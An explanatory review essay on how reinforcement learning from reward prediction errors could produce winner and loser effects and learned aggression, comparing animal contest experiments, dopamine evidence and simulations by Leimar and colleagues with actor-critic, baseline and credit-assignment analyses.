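# Success-reinforced aggression in reinforcement learning and brain-like agents

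## What are winner effects, and what is reward-prediction-error learning?

Success-reinforced aggression is a tendency to attack more readily because earlier attacks paid off. The best-studied example in animals is the winner effect, in which winning one contest makes an animal more likely to win a later one against an opponent it has never met. The loser effect is a fall in the chance of winning after a defeat. Yan, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Winner and loser effects*, pooled 168 measurements from arachnids, crustaceans, fishes, insects, mammals and reptiles. Previous winners won about two-thirds of their later fights, and previous losers lost about two-thirds of theirs. The effects are common, though Leimar and McNamara (2023) note in *Game theory in biology* that not every species shows them.

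Something similar could happen in any system that learns from reward. Many AI programs learn this way, and neuroscientists think brains partly do too, by tracking the difference between the reward they get and the reward they expected. If winning is rewarding, this kind of learning should strengthen aggressive acts that came just before a win. Whether it should also produce a winner effect is less obvious, because that depends on exactly what the term covers.

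Researchers use "winner effect" in more than one sense. In *Winner and Loser Effects and Social Rank in Humans*, Smith and Dukas (2024) contrast the narrow definition given above with a looser one, which requires only that past winners behave more aggressively. They prefer a still broader definition that covers every trait that changes after a contest. An animal that attacks more often after a win and then loses those fights shows a winner effect under the looser definition but not the narrow one.

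### Rigging the first fight

If a researcher stages contests between animals and finds that the winners tend to win again, the reason may simply be that the winners were stronger to begin with. Bégin, Beaugrand and Zayan (1996), in *Selecting dominants and subordinates at conflict outcome…*, showed how large this distortion can be. To illustrate, suppose that the stronger animal always wins and that experience changes nothing. Two of three randomly chosen animals fight, and the winner then fights the third. The third animal is the strongest of the three one time in three, so the earlier winner wins its second fight two times in three, even though there is no winner effect.

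Bégin and colleagues therefore argued that when animals sort themselves into winners and losers, a success rate above one half proves nothing. Past winners have to beat neutral opponents at least two-thirds of the time, and past losers have to win less than a third of their fights. If past winners meet past losers, the bar rises to 83%. (In the simple case, a past winner loses such a fight only if both animals in its original pair were weaker than both animals in the other pair, which happens one time in six.)

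A cleaner remedy is to choose at random which animals will win and then rig the first contest so that they do. The winners in such a forced-win test are no stronger on average than the losers, so a later difference between them has to come from the experience. Smith and Dukas describe a classic example, which Bakker and colleagues carried out in 1989 with male three-spined sticklebacks, a small territorial fish. Territory owners tend to beat intruders, so the experimenters gave a male a win by putting another fish into his tank, or a defeat by putting him into the tank of another resident male. Each male then met an inexperienced fish of the same size in a tank that was new to both, so that neither had the owner's advantage. Of the males with a rigged win, 65% won this second fight, while all the males with a rigged defeat lost it.

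Testing the winner against a new opponent matters as much as rigging the first contest. In a rematch, the loser might recognise the winner and give way, and the winner would then win again without having changed.

The winner effect is hard to dismiss as an artefact of selection, even though the pooled figure from Yan and colleagues, two-thirds, is just what selection alone can produce. Their collection included both studies that let animals sort themselves into winners and losers and studies that assigned wins at random, and they found no significant difference between the two. If selection explained the whole effect, the randomly assigned winners should have won only about half of their later fights, and the two kinds of study should have given different results. The lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence that self-selection adds no bias, and Yan and colleagues still advise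 against self-selection.

People seem to show a similar effect. Smith and Dukas told volunteers that they would play two rounds of the shooting game *Overwatch* against two different people elsewhere in the building. The opponents were computer-controlled, and the experimenters randomly gave each volunteer a weak or a strong one for the first round. In the second round everyone faced the same moderately difficult opponent, and the first-round winners did better than the losers. The same happened with a reading test, where the experimenters rigged the first result with easier or harder texts and made-up scores. Both experiments compared winners only with losers, so we can't tell how much winning helped and how much losing hurt.

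### What a win can change

The reading test gave the volunteers nobody to attack, so the first result cannot have changed only their readiness to fight.

Perkes and Laskowski (2025), in *Bayesian updating for self-assessment explains social dominance and winner–loser effects*, sort the possible mechanisms by what the contest changes. The first is the animal's ability. A fight might make an animal more skilled, or leave it in better or worse physical shape, which would change its chances in the next fight even if it behaved exactly as before. The second is aggressiveness, meaning the rule that determines how the animal behaves in a given situation. If this rule changes, the animal may attack in circumstances where it used to hold back. The third is the animal's estimate of its own strength, which is an input to the rule and can change while the rule stays the same. An animal that always puts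 more effort into fights it expects to win will try harder once it believes it is strong, and the extra effort makes a win more likely.

Behaviour provides some evidence about which of these is at work. In *Prior contest experience exerts a long-term influence on subsequent winner and loser effects*, Lan and Hsu (2011) staged 480 contests between mangrove killifish. Two months earlier, they had measured each fish's competitive ability by letting matched fish fight until one won. A month before the final contest, they gave every fish either a rigged win against a smaller habitual loser or a rigged defeat against a larger habitual winner. The day before the contest, they gave one fish in each pair a second rigged win or defeat.

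Fish that had lost a contest the previous day were less likely to start a threat display, attack first, or win contests that never became physical. The previous day's result had no detectable effect on how long physical fights lasted, which depended on the ability that Lan and Hsu had measured two months before. So the recent experience seems to have changed what the fish were willing to do, with little sign that it changed how well they could fight.

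The remaining explanations are that winning makes a fish more aggressive or that it makes the fish think it is strong. Either would make it attack sooner, so counts of attacks and displays cannot show which is right, though Lan and Hsu favour the second.

### Learning from prediction errors

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program learns what to do from the results of its own actions. In the standard vocabulary, set out in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the learner is the agent and everything it interacts with is its environment. At each step the agent takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the immediate outcome was. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. Nobody tells the agent which action was correct, so it has to try actions and see what results.

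Immediate reward alone is a poor measure of an action's value, because many actions bring reward only later. An animal that drives a rival away from a feeding ground, for example, gets no food immediately. Many agents therefore also learn a value function, which estimates the future reward to expect from a situation or an action. A discount factor between 0 and 1 sets how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one. An agent with a value function can learn to rate an undisturbed feeding ground highly before it has eaten there.

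The agent updates its estimates using the reward prediction error, which is the reward received plus the value now expected, minus the value expected before. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a defeat 0, nothing of value follows the fight, and the agent expected 0.5 beforehand. A win then gives an error of +0.5, and a defeat gives −0.5. If a run of wins raises the expectation to 0.9, the next win gives an error of only +0.1, while a defeat gives −0.9. As the agent comes to expect wins, each further win changes its estimates less and a defeat changes them more.

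Lan and Hsu's killifish only partly fit prediction-error learning. Fish that had lost a rigged fight a month earlier showed a clear winner effect after a new win, while fish that had won one showed none, as expected if a win surprises a loser more. But the earlier losers also reacted more strongly to a new defeat, and a simple prediction-error learner should have reacted less because it already expected to lose.

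In actor-critic learning, a critic learns the value function and an actor holds the policy. After each step, the critic computes the prediction error and uses it to correct its value estimate. The actor uses the same error to make the action it just took more likely if the error was positive and less likely if it was negative. When the reward arrives only at the end of a long fight, the update equations must also solve the credit assignment problem, which is to determine which of the many earlier actions to strengthen.

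Dopamine, a chemical signal that certain midbrain cells release, links reward-prediction-error learning to brains. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (Schultz, 2024) reviews the evidence. These cells fire a short burst when a reward is better than predicted, fall quiet briefly when it is worse, and do not respond when it is just as predicted. The same drink of juice can therefore excite or inhibit them, depending on what the animal expected. Recordings alone would show only a correlation, but experimenters have also activated the cells with electrodes or light. Monkeys and rodents repeat behaviour that produces this stimulation, and rodents avoid options that lead to inhibition of the cells. Once an animal has learned to expect the stimulation, omitting it produces a dip in dopamine activity at the moment it was due.

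Schultz advocates this theory, and some of the experiments come from his own laboratory. The evidence is still strong because it combines recordings with interventions, but it does not show that all dopamine signals are prediction errors. Schultz lists other signals, including a very fast response to almost any noticeable stimulus and slower changes that accompany movement and arousal. Fighting involves a lot of movement and arousal, so a rise in dopamine during a fight does not necessarily mean that the animal is learning from a win.

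### From repeating a success to a winner effect

A reinforcement learner repeats actions that were rewarded. An agent that beats a rival by charging at it may charge at the same rival the next time they meet, because it has learned something about that rival. A winner effect requires the learning to carry over to an opponent the agent has never met and to make the agent more likely to win.

Neither step is automatic. Beating one rival won't change how an agent behaves towards the next if its policy treats each rival as a separate situation, but everything it learned from the first fight will carry over if the policy ignores who the opponent is. Extra attacks also win contests only against opponents that back down or fight badly. Against an opponent that hits back hard, the same learning could make an agent attack more but win less. Some biologists have begun to simulate animals that learn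 by mechanisms like these, and Leimar and McNamara see such simulations as a way to work out when winner and loser effects should appear.

In artificial agents, "aggression" means how often the agent takes an action that harms or excludes a rival, which a researcher can count from a log of its moves. A high count is not evidence of anger or intent to harm, since an agent that keeps blocking a rival's path to food may have learned only that food tends to follow when it stands in that spot. The count also depends on the game, because an agent that has no harmful action available will score zero whatever it has learned.

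One advantage of programs over fish is that a researcher can copy an agent, rig a win for one copy, let both keep learning, and then test each against the same new opponent. Because the copies started out identical, selection cannot explain a difference between them. But both copies must fight the same amount before the test, or practice could explain the difference.

The question is whether an agent that learns only from reward prediction errors becomes more likely to beat a new opponent of equal strength after it wins a contest rigged in its favor. If it does, is that because the win strengthened the aggressive acts that came before it?

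## How does a win come to be credited to aggression?

In the simplest possible contest, the agent either attacks or holds back, then wins or loses, with no later rewards. An actor-critic learner keeps two numbers for this contest. The critic's number, V, is its estimate of the reward to expect. The actor's number is its preference for attacking, which sets the probability p of an attack. A preference of 0 gives p = 0.5, and each one-unit increase multiplies the odds of attacking by about 2.7. *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution* (Leimar and Bshary, 2022) defines the preference this way for simulated animals that choose between aggression and submission.

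If the agent attacks and receives a reward r, it updates both numbers:

```
error d = r − V
V changes by a_w × d
preference changes by a_p × d × (1 − p)
```

Here d is the reward prediction error, without the term for later value because nothing follows the contest. The learning rates a_w and a_p set how fast the critic and the actor change. The factor 1 − p keeps the change small when the agent was almost certain to attack. If the agent holds back instead, its preference for attacking changes by −a_p × d × p, so a good result after holding back makes attacking less likely. The rule has no bias towards aggression, because a win strengthens whatever the agent did before it, including waiting.

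Suppose a_w is 0.2, a_p is 0.5, and V and the preference both start at 0. The agent attacks four times. It wins the first three contests, receiving a reward of 1 each time, and loses the fourth, receiving −1. The last column shows a learner with no critic, which uses the raw reward as its error.

| Contest | Error | V afterwards | Preference afterwards | Chance of attacking | Preference without a critic |
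|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Win | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 56% | 0.25 |
| Win | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 60% | 0.47 |
| Win | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 63% | 0.66 |
| Loss | −1.49 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 57% | 0.49 |

Three wins raise the chance of an attack from 50% to 63%. The critic's prediction is 0.49 when the defeat occurs, so the defeat produces a larger error than any of the wins and removes about nine-tenths of what the last two wins added. So far, only readiness to attack has changed, which is not yet a winner effect.

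### Why an expected win teaches less

The third win adds only half as much to the preference as the first. Most of the drop occurs because the critic's estimate V has risen, so the same reward produces an error of 0.64 instead of 1. The rest comes from the factor 1 − p, which falls as the agent becomes more likely to attack.

If the agent keeps attacking and winning, its preference reaches 0.89 after ten wins and levels off at about 0.96, which gives a 72% chance of attacking. Each win closes a fifth of the gap between V and 1, so the errors shrink quickly. This limit holds only if the agent attacks every time. If it sometimes holds back and gets nothing, V settles below 1, so a winning attack is still better than expected and the preference keeps rising.

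A shrinking error doesn't reduce the aggression the agent has already learned, and an error of zero leaves the preference unchanged. Schultz describes the same pattern when an animal repeatedly receives the same reward. The error falls towards zero as the prediction rises, and the prediction then stays at that level. An experimenter who recorded only prediction errors would see the signal fade in a habitual winner and might conclude that fighting no longer mattered to the animal, even though it still attacked as often as before.

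Under this rule, the preference for attacking falls only when an attack turns out worse than expected or holding back turns out better. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, a study of midbrain dopamine cells, models animals' choices with a similar rule that has the same error and the same factor 1 − p. But its rule also includes a form of forgetting, shrinking the existing preference by a fixed proportion on every trial before adding that trial's update. In such a learner, the preference for attacking would fall over a long run of fully expected wins, because the wins would no longer replace what the agent forgets. So how long learned aggression lasts depends partly on an assumption about forgetting that is separate from prediction errors.

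### What the critic changes

Without a critic, the preference reaches 0.66 after three wins and 1.55 after ten, compared with 0.55 and 0.89 with a critic, and it never levels off. The learners differ most in how they respond to a defeat. After ten wins, a defeat lowers the preference of the learner with a critic by 0.28, which is more than its last six wins combined had raised it. The learner without a critic loses only 0.09, less than it gained from the tenth win. If a defeat gave a reward of 0 instead of −1, the learner without a critic would learn nothing from it.

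In this role V is a baseline, which the learner subtracts from the reward to set how strongly it reinforces an action. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) works out the case where rewards are 0 or 1 and the baseline is the average success rate over a batch of attempts. At a success rate of 90%, a win gets a weight of 0.1 and a defeat gets −0.9. One defeat therefore counts as much as nine wins, and since the agent wins nine times for every defeat, the total weights of wins and defeats are equal in size.

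Experiments in *Zero Collapse* (2026) show how a baseline can affect learning in practice. They used a task in which the reward dropped to zero beyond a threshold. Without a baseline, a zero reward contributed nothing to the update, and learners repeatedly fell out of the region where rewards were high. A positive baseline turned the zeros into negative signals and kept performance much steadier. At a learning rate ten times higher, however, some runs failed even with the baseline, and the baseline made much less difference when the program adjusted its own step sizes.

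Oddly, the baseline has no effect on the average update. Weighting the updates for attacking and holding back by how often the agent does each gives

```
average change in preference =
    a_p × p × (1 − p) × (average reward for attacking
                         − average reward for holding back)
```

V cancels out, so at any given p the average update is the same with or without a critic. Individual updates differ, and since each one changes what the agent does next, the two learners can still end up with different policies.

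The cancellation also requires that the agent learn from its own current behaviour. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) examines agents that learn from stored experience generated by a different policy. The choice of baseline changes what these agents end up learning, and one way of shifting the baseline amounts to training them to imitate the stored behaviour. An agent trained this way on recordings of aggressive players could stay aggressive partly because it was imitating them, regardless of how much reward their attacks had earned.

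### Credit that the attack did not earn

The average-change formula credits attacking only with the difference between its result and that of holding back, so if the rival would have yielded anyway, the average change is zero. But an agent experiences individual contests, not averages, and in each contest it sees the result of only the option it chose.

In the worked example, the agent attacked and won three times. Its preference rises to 0.55 whether the attacks drove the rival off or the rival was about to leave anyway, because the rewards are the same in both cases. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares this kind of learning to the fallacy *post hoc ergo propter hoc*, "after this, therefore because of this". Standard policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust a policy in whatever way seems to raise reward, credit an action with every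 reward that comes later. The errors cancel out with enough experience, but the agent may need a lot.

Suppose the agent now holds back once, and the rival yields anyway. The reward of 1 is still higher than the critic's estimate of 0.49, so the agent becomes more inclined to hold back. Its preference for attacking falls from 0.55 to 0.39, which corrects part of the mistake.

The agent may never correct the rest. When both options earn the same reward, the average change in preference is zero whatever the current preference is, so nothing pulls the agent back towards indifference. Its preference drifts up and down while V rises towards 1, and then stops changing. Agents that start from the same three wins could end up attacking anywhere from about 46% to 72% of the time, depending on which options they happen to try next, but their average preference will still be the 0.55 produced by those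 three coincidental wins.

This changes if wounds from fighting lower the reward for each attack by 0.1. Holding back is then slightly better, and the average update reduces the agent's preference for attacking. The reduction is small, about 0.012 per contest, so it would take roughly 45 contests to undo the effect of three early wins.

An actor-critic learner has a further difficulty because it doesn't estimate each action's value separately. *Learning the payoffs and costs of actions* simulated learners that had to estimate the benefits and costs of two actions. A learner that kept separate values for each action got both right, though more slowly for the inferior action, which it rarely chose. The actor-critic learner got only the better action right. Its critic's estimate converged on the value of the action it usually took, which was the wrong standard for judging the other. In the same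 way, a habitual attacker's estimate of a contest's value comes to reflect the value of attacking, and it may have learned very little about what would happen if it left its rivals alone.

### When the win comes late

When the reward comes only at the end of a fight, one way to assign credit is an eligibility trace, a temporary mark on each recent action that fades with time. When a prediction error occurs, the agent updates every marked action in proportion to its remaining trace. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, which applies actor-critic learning to behavioural therapy for autism, gives the standard version, in which the trace starts at 1 and is multiplied at each step by the discount factor and a decay rate between 0 and 1.

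With a discount factor of 0.9 and a decay rate of 0.8, 72% of an action's trace remains after each step. Suppose an animal bites its rival and then circles for three steps before the rival flees. By then the bite's trace has dropped to 0.37, while the last step of circling has a trace of 1. The circling gets most of the credit even if the bite decided the fight. The trace reflects how recent an action was, which is often a reasonable but imperfect guide to whether it mattered.

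Bootstrapping handles the delay differently, using the critic's estimates in place of a reward that hasn't arrived. The agent learns from the full prediction error, which includes the value it now expects. Suppose the critic values facing a rival at 0.3 and seeing a rival back away at 0.8. If an attack makes the rival back away, the error is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.3 = +0.42, and the agent strengthens attacking before it has won anything. This helps when the benefit is remote, as in the game Gathering, where an agent that tags a rival collects the extra apples only later. But errors in the critic's estimates also affect what the agent learns. If rivals usually return after backing away, the agent will keep reinforcing attacks that make them retreat until the critic lowers the value it assigns to a retreating rival.

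Leimar and Bshary mostly avoid the delay by rewarding their simulated animals immediately for the aggressive act itself, which leaves little credit to assign. The size of this reward is an inherited trait that evolves over generations. The animals also receive a penalty when an opponent fights back, so they mainly learn which opponents make the penalty outweigh the reward. The model is less direct evidence on whether a win by itself can teach an animal to fight, because aggression is rewarding before the animal has won anything.

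### Early lock-in

The average update contains the factor p × (1 − p), where p is the probability that the agent attacks. This factor is 0.25 when the agent attacks half the time and about 0.01 when it attacks 99% of the time. So if holding back is the better option, an agent that attacks 99% of the time learns this about 25 times more slowly than one that attacks half the time, mainly because it rarely holds back.

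A badly chosen baseline can prevent correction, not just slow it. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) gave learners a choice between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0, with the baseline fixed at −1. Even the worthless action scored above that baseline, so taking it made the learner more likely to take it again. They ran 100 learners at each of three step sizes, and 5%, 14% and 22% got stuck on the worthless action, from the smallest step size to the largest. In a harder problem with three actions, every learner that used the value function as its baseline moved toward the best action.

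Those learners used natural policy gradient, a variant that divides each update by the probability of the action taken, so a rare action causes a very large update. Earlier work, which *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) reviews, proved that without a baseline this variant can fail forever, even when the rewards contain no noise, because a few repetitions of an inferior action can make it so likely that the learner never tries the best one again. The 2023 paper adds a proof that with the value function as the baseline, and a suitable learning rate, the learner reaches the best policy with probability 1. The baseline works by preventing a few samples from making an action too likely. Baselines are usually said to help by making updates less variable, but here the variance is unbounded with or without one.

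The rule in the worked example doesn't divide by the probability, and it behaves better. Chung and colleagues prove a convergence result in favour of ordinary policy gradient on the same two-action problem. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) shows that the trouble returns with more actions, at least in a continuous-time approximation of a learner without a critic. A learning rate slightly below the difference in average reward is small enough for two actions, but with many actions it may have to be as small as the square of that difference. If the difference is 0.1, the learning rate may have to be nearer 0.01 than 0.1.

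The bad case arises when two good actions are nearly equal and there are many poor ones. Imagine a fighter for which charging and threatening work about equally well and everything else is useless. While it is discarding the useless moves, its preferences for charging and threatening both rise, but chance makes one rise faster. By the time the useless moves are gone, the fighter almost always charges or almost always threatens, depending on which preference happened to rise faster. If the neglected move is slightly better, the fighter can take a very long time to return to it. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) extends the guarantee for small learning rates to ordinary step-by-step learning, and again requires a rate that depends on the square of the smallest difference.

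Lock-in of this kind is usually not permanent. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) proves that, in continuous time, a learner with any fixed learning rate eventually settles on the best action, provided that no two actions have the same average reward. This condition fails when a rival would have yielded anyway and attacking earns exactly as much as holding back, so the theorem does not rule out a lasting habit of attacking that began by accident.

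Lock-in can also occur without luck. *Connect the Dots* (2026) analyses a learner that faces two situations, one more common than the other, each with its own best action. The learner comes to prefer the common situation's action in general, and for a long time it may choose that action in both situations, even though it is told which one it is in. This result concerns the average update, so adding a baseline would not prevent it. An agent that mostly met weak rivals could keep attacking strong ones long after it had the information to tell them apart.

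Simulated animals show lock-in too. In *Behavioural specialization and learning in social networks*, Leimar, Dall and colleagues (2022) simulated groups of learners with equal fighting ability playing the hawk–dove game, in which a hawk fights for a resource and a dove gives way to hawks. A hawk that won got a reward of 1, and a hawk that lost to another hawk got −2. With actor-critic learning, the groups eventually split into individuals that nearly always played hawk and individuals that nearly always played dove. Leimar and colleagues suspect that this lock-in is unrealistic, because in experiments animals reverse a learned choice faster than actor-critic learners do. Simulated lock-in may therefore exaggerate how firmly a few wins would fix an animal's behaviour.

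An arbitrary commitment can become a good one when the opponents also learn. McNamara, Dall and colleagues (2024), in *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition*, give an example with five players who repeatedly choose between two actions, each scoring one point for every other player who chose differently. If everyone chooses at random, each player averages 2 points. If one player always chooses the same action while the other four learn, the learners come to choose the opposite action two-thirds of the time, and the player who never changes averages 2.67. Similarly, in a contest between hawks and doves, an animal that keeps attacking because of some early luck may teach its neighbours to give way, which makes attacking its best option. A test would then show that attacking benefits the animal, though it might not have if the animal had begun by waiting.

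Designers can also counter lock-in by changing the baseline. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) does this for language-model agents that learn from matches whose outcomes have become too uniform. Its training method raises the baseline for the dominant outcome and lowers it for rare ones, so another win of the usual kind gives less reinforcement to the behaviour that produced it, and an unusual result gives more.

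### Comparing an attack with what would otherwise have happened

False credit would disappear if the agent could find out what holding back would have earned. The agent might ask what usually happens when it holds back in similar situations, which *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) calls a what-if query. Or it might ask whether the rival it just beat would have left without being attacked, which the paper calls a hindsight query. Under suitable conditions, an agent can answer the what-if query from ordinary experience by trying both options and comparing the results. Such experience can't in general answer the hindsight query, which depends on the particular circumstances of one fight, and reinforcement learning has made little use of hindsight queries.

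*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* proposes using hindsight to compare the reward with an estimate of what other actions would have earned if everything outside the agent's control had stayed the same. If the rival was already exhausted, the estimate accounts for that, so an attack gets little credit for a win that would have happened anyway.

In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) built a small test that separates skill from luck. The agent's first action sends it down one of two paths. On the skill path, its last action decides whether it gets 1 or 0, while on the luck path a coin flip decides. An agent that wins on the luck path should give its last action no credit, but most of the methods they tested gave it some. One method that gave it none was the advantage, which is the value of an action minus the average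 value of the situation. It is zero here because both final actions on the luck path are worth the same. But to compute the advantage, an agent has to know what both actions are worth, so it must already have tried them.

The advantage does not measure credit correctly for the first action, the choice of path. Under random play, each path is worth 0.5 on average, so choosing either one has an advantage of zero. Li and colleagues argue that choosing the skill path deserves more credit when the agent goes on to win there, because the agent's choices decided the result.

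Their own method starts from a recorded contest. It replaces some of the agent's actions with alternatives, keeps chance events the same wherever the replay matches the original, and measures how much the reward falls. It repeats this for different sets of actions and credits each action with its average contribution, called the Shapley value in game theory. Suppose an animal threatens a rival and then bites it, and either action alone would have made the rival flee. Replacing just one of them with waiting changes nothing, so a method that tested one action at a time would give both zero credit. Replacing both makes the animal lose, and the Shapley value splits the credit equally between them. If the rival would have fled anyway, no replacement changes the result and neither action gets credit.

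How much credit an attack gets depends on what the method replaces it with. During training, Li and colleagues draw the replacement from the agent's current policy. If the agent nearly always attacks, the replacement is usually another attack, so even an attack that won the fight gets little credit. If the replacement came from a fixed policy of waiting, the attack would get full credit for the same win.

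In tests on three small problems, learners using this method needed less experience than those using earlier methods, some of which never learned the task. The method has to simulate how each contest would have gone with different actions. That is easy when a problem has few possible situations, but an animal that has just won a fight can't replay it to see what would have happened if it had acted differently.

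## When does a win over one opponent change behaviour towards the next?

The biologist Olof Leimar has built simulations in which learners can treat each rival as a separate case, treat all rivals alike, or do something in between. In *The Evolution of Social Dominance through Reinforcement Learning*, Leimar (2021) simulated groups of animals that use actor-critic learning to decide whether to attack each other or submit. Leimar and Bshary extended the model a year later. Earlier modellers had mostly assumed winner and loser effects and studied their consequences for the group. In these two models, the learning itself evolves, so that researchers can find out when such effects should appear. Leimar and McNamara defend the use of simple learning rules because calculating the best response to a whole group of rivals would be too hard for the modellers, and probably for the animals too.

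### A general weight and a weight for each rival

Each simulated animal keeps a general weight, which changes with every contest, and a separate weight for each rival it meets. Its preference for attacking a particular opponent is

```
preference = f × (general weight)
           + (1 − f) × (weight for this opponent)
           + s × (observed relative strength)
```

As before, a higher preference means a higher chance of attacking. The generalisation factor f is an inherited number between 0 and 1. The last term represents the difference in strength that the animal observes, and s sets how much it relies on this. Only about half of the variation in these noisy observations reflects real differences in fighting ability. Learning doesn't change s, so whatever happened in its earlier fights, an animal will be more likely to attack a newcomer if it can see that it is stronger.

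If f is 0, the general weight has no effect. However much a win raises the weight for the beaten rival, the animal's preference for attacking a stranger stays the same, so learning produces no winner effect. If f is 1, the weights for particular rivals have no effect, and a win over one rival changes behaviour towards all of them equally.

For intermediate values of f, the carry-over from one win depends on the square of f, so it is smaller than f might suggest. The standard actor-critic rule changes each weight in proportion to its influence on the preference. When f is small, a win changes the general weight only a little, and that small change then has little effect on behaviour towards the next opponent. The table compares the effect of a win with its effect on a learner that has only one weight.

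| f | Change towards the beaten rival | Change towards a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At f = 0.25, a win changes behaviour towards a stranger only a tenth as much as behaviour towards the beaten rival. But fights with every opponent update the general weight, so these small effects add up. If an animal in a group of eight beats each of the other seven once, and each win has the same effect, its preference for attacking a stranger rises by 0.44. A single rigged win might therefore have no visible effect on an animal that would show a clear winner effect after a season of wins.

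### What the simulated animals find rewarding

In each round of a contest, each animal either attacks or submits. Attacking is rewarded in itself, but if both animals attack, each receives a penalty that depends on their relative strength. The penalty is about 1 for each animal if they are equally strong. If one animal is stronger by half a unit, which is one standard deviation of fighting ability in the simulated population, its penalty drops to about 0.61 and its opponent's rises to about 1.65.

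Winning brings no separate reward, but it benefits the agent because the loser stops fighting back, so the agent can keep collecting the reward for attacking without penalty.

Leimar and Bshary (2022), in *Effects of local versus global competition on reproductive skew and sex differences*, show how much evolution can change the reward for attacking. They added a trait that lets dominant animals interfere with the reproduction of those below them, and compared two kinds of competition. In purely local competition, a group produces the same number of offspring however its members divide them, so an animal gains by taking a larger share. In purely global competition, an animal's success depends on how many offspring it has compared with the whole population, so interfering with a neighbour's reproduction brings little or no benefit.

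Under local competition, the reward for attacking evolved to 0.95, or 0.94 when fighting injuries reduced an animal's ability to care for its young. Under global competition, it evolved to 0.82, or 0.57 when injuries reduced parental care. The simulation with the highest reward had about ten times as much fighting as the one with the lowest. All these values are below 1, so a fight between equals brings each animal more penalty than reward, and both gradually learn to attack less.

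This kind of inherited bias doesn't depend on the details of dominance contests. McNamara and colleagues found that biases in how learners value their actions readily evolve in simpler games, including the hawk–dove game. In many cases the population evolved towards a level of bias at which animals with either more or less bias did better than average, which favours a split into different types of learner. Two animals with the same history of wins could then learn different amounts of aggression, because they inherited different biases towards attacking.

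### Staged contests with strangers

Leimar and Bshary simulated 2,000 groups of eight competing animals over a breeding season. Each pair could have up to ten contests. A contest ended when one animal attacked and the other submitted for a set number of rounds in a row, or in a draw when both submitted for long enough. The survivors then reproduced, partly according to rank. The 12 simulated cases combined four ways of dividing contested offspring among the ranks with three proportions of offspring that were contested (20%, 50% and 100%). In each case, the researchers let the learning traits evolve over thousands of generations before measuring behaviour.

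A hierarchy formed in all 12 cases. Nearly all pairs settled dominance in their first contest, and most of the fighting happened early in the season. Stronger animals usually ranked higher. The correlation between rank and fighting ability was 0.85 to 0.89 in most cases, and somewhat lower when only the top animal got any of the contested offspring.

After the season, each survivor met a new opponent with no experience and the same fighting ability. The survivors had recovered from their injuries but remembered what they had learned. Top-ranked animals won more than half of these contests, which is a winner effect. Low-ranked animals showed a loser effect, which was clearly stronger than the winner effect. The top-ranked animals also took the most damage in these contests, because they were prepared to fight hard.

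The animals had earned their ranks, so this was not a forced-win test. Matching opponents for strength removes the most obvious problem with using earned ranks, and the recovery period removes another, so the results do point to learning. But an animal's rank reflects a whole season of contests, and strong animals had also felt smaller penalties in each fight. We can't tell from the simulation how much a single lucky win would have changed an animal that was no stronger than its rivals.

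The generalisation factor, f, affected the result more than any other trait. When Leimar and Bshary raised it from its evolved value to 0.5 in one case, the winner and loser effects both became stronger, with the top ranks fighting more and the bottom ranks less. Evolution did not favour values that high in the simulations with interference. Leimar and Bshary report that f evolved to about 0.25 under purely local competition and to between 0.08 and 0.10 otherwise. At 0.1, only about 1% of what an animal learns from a win over one rival carries over to a stranger. Most of what these animals learned was about particular opponents, and their winner and loser effects came from the small part they generalised.

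### When it pays to give up

Loser effects were strongest when most reproduction did not depend on rank. Each group of eight competitors had 16 offspring on average. Suppose 20% of these are contested and the top animal gets all the contested ones. If all eight animals survive, they share the other 12.8 equally, so the top animal has 4.8 offspring and the rest have 1.6 each. An animal that gives up on dominance still has 1.6 offspring and avoids injuries from fighting. If all 16 are contested and go to the top animal, an animal that gives up early has none.

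Leimar and Bshary call the first pattern an opt-out loser effect. By generalising from defeats by one or two rivals, a weak animal avoids fights with others that it would probably also lose. In some groups, low-ranked animals submitted to certain rivals in their first contest and never fought them. When the number of offspring rose steadily with rank, weaker animals still gained from moving up the hierarchy, so they kept competing and the loser effects were much smaller. Leimar's 2021 model assumed this steady relationship, with all reproduction contested, which probably explains its weaker loser effects.

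Smith and Dukas, in *Adaptive significance of winner and loser effects*, make a similar argument without a learning model. They propose that the two effects help animals behave as suits their rank, and note that researchers had paid little critical attention to why loser effects would be useful. An animal that submits after a defeat loses more contests, but it may still do better than one that keeps fighting if it avoids enough injuries.

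The balance between winner and loser effects also matters for the group. *Models of winner and loser effects* used simulations to compare the costs of forming a hierarchy under different combinations of the two. Strong winner effects with weak loser effects made the whole group more aggressive, raised the costs and made the hierarchy harder to maintain. Animals that learned from their victories but not from their defeats would be more likely to keep fighting than to back down. Weak winner effects with strong loser effects cut the costs and kept ranks stable.

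Leimar found, however, that very strong winner and loser effects made hierarchies form more slowly, particularly in larger groups, and in extreme cases prevented them from forming. An animal that generalises everything it learns from one opponent to all the others can't learn to submit to one rival and attack another.

### Why fighting has to cost something

In the first model from Leimar and Bshary, damage from fighting lowers an animal's effective fighting ability for the rest of the season and raises its risk of dying before reproduction. A round of fighting between equals adds one unit of damage to each. After 25 such rounds, an animal has lost half a unit of fighting ability, enough to turn an average fighter into a fairly weak one. The direct risk of death is smaller, at about 4% for 100 units of damage.

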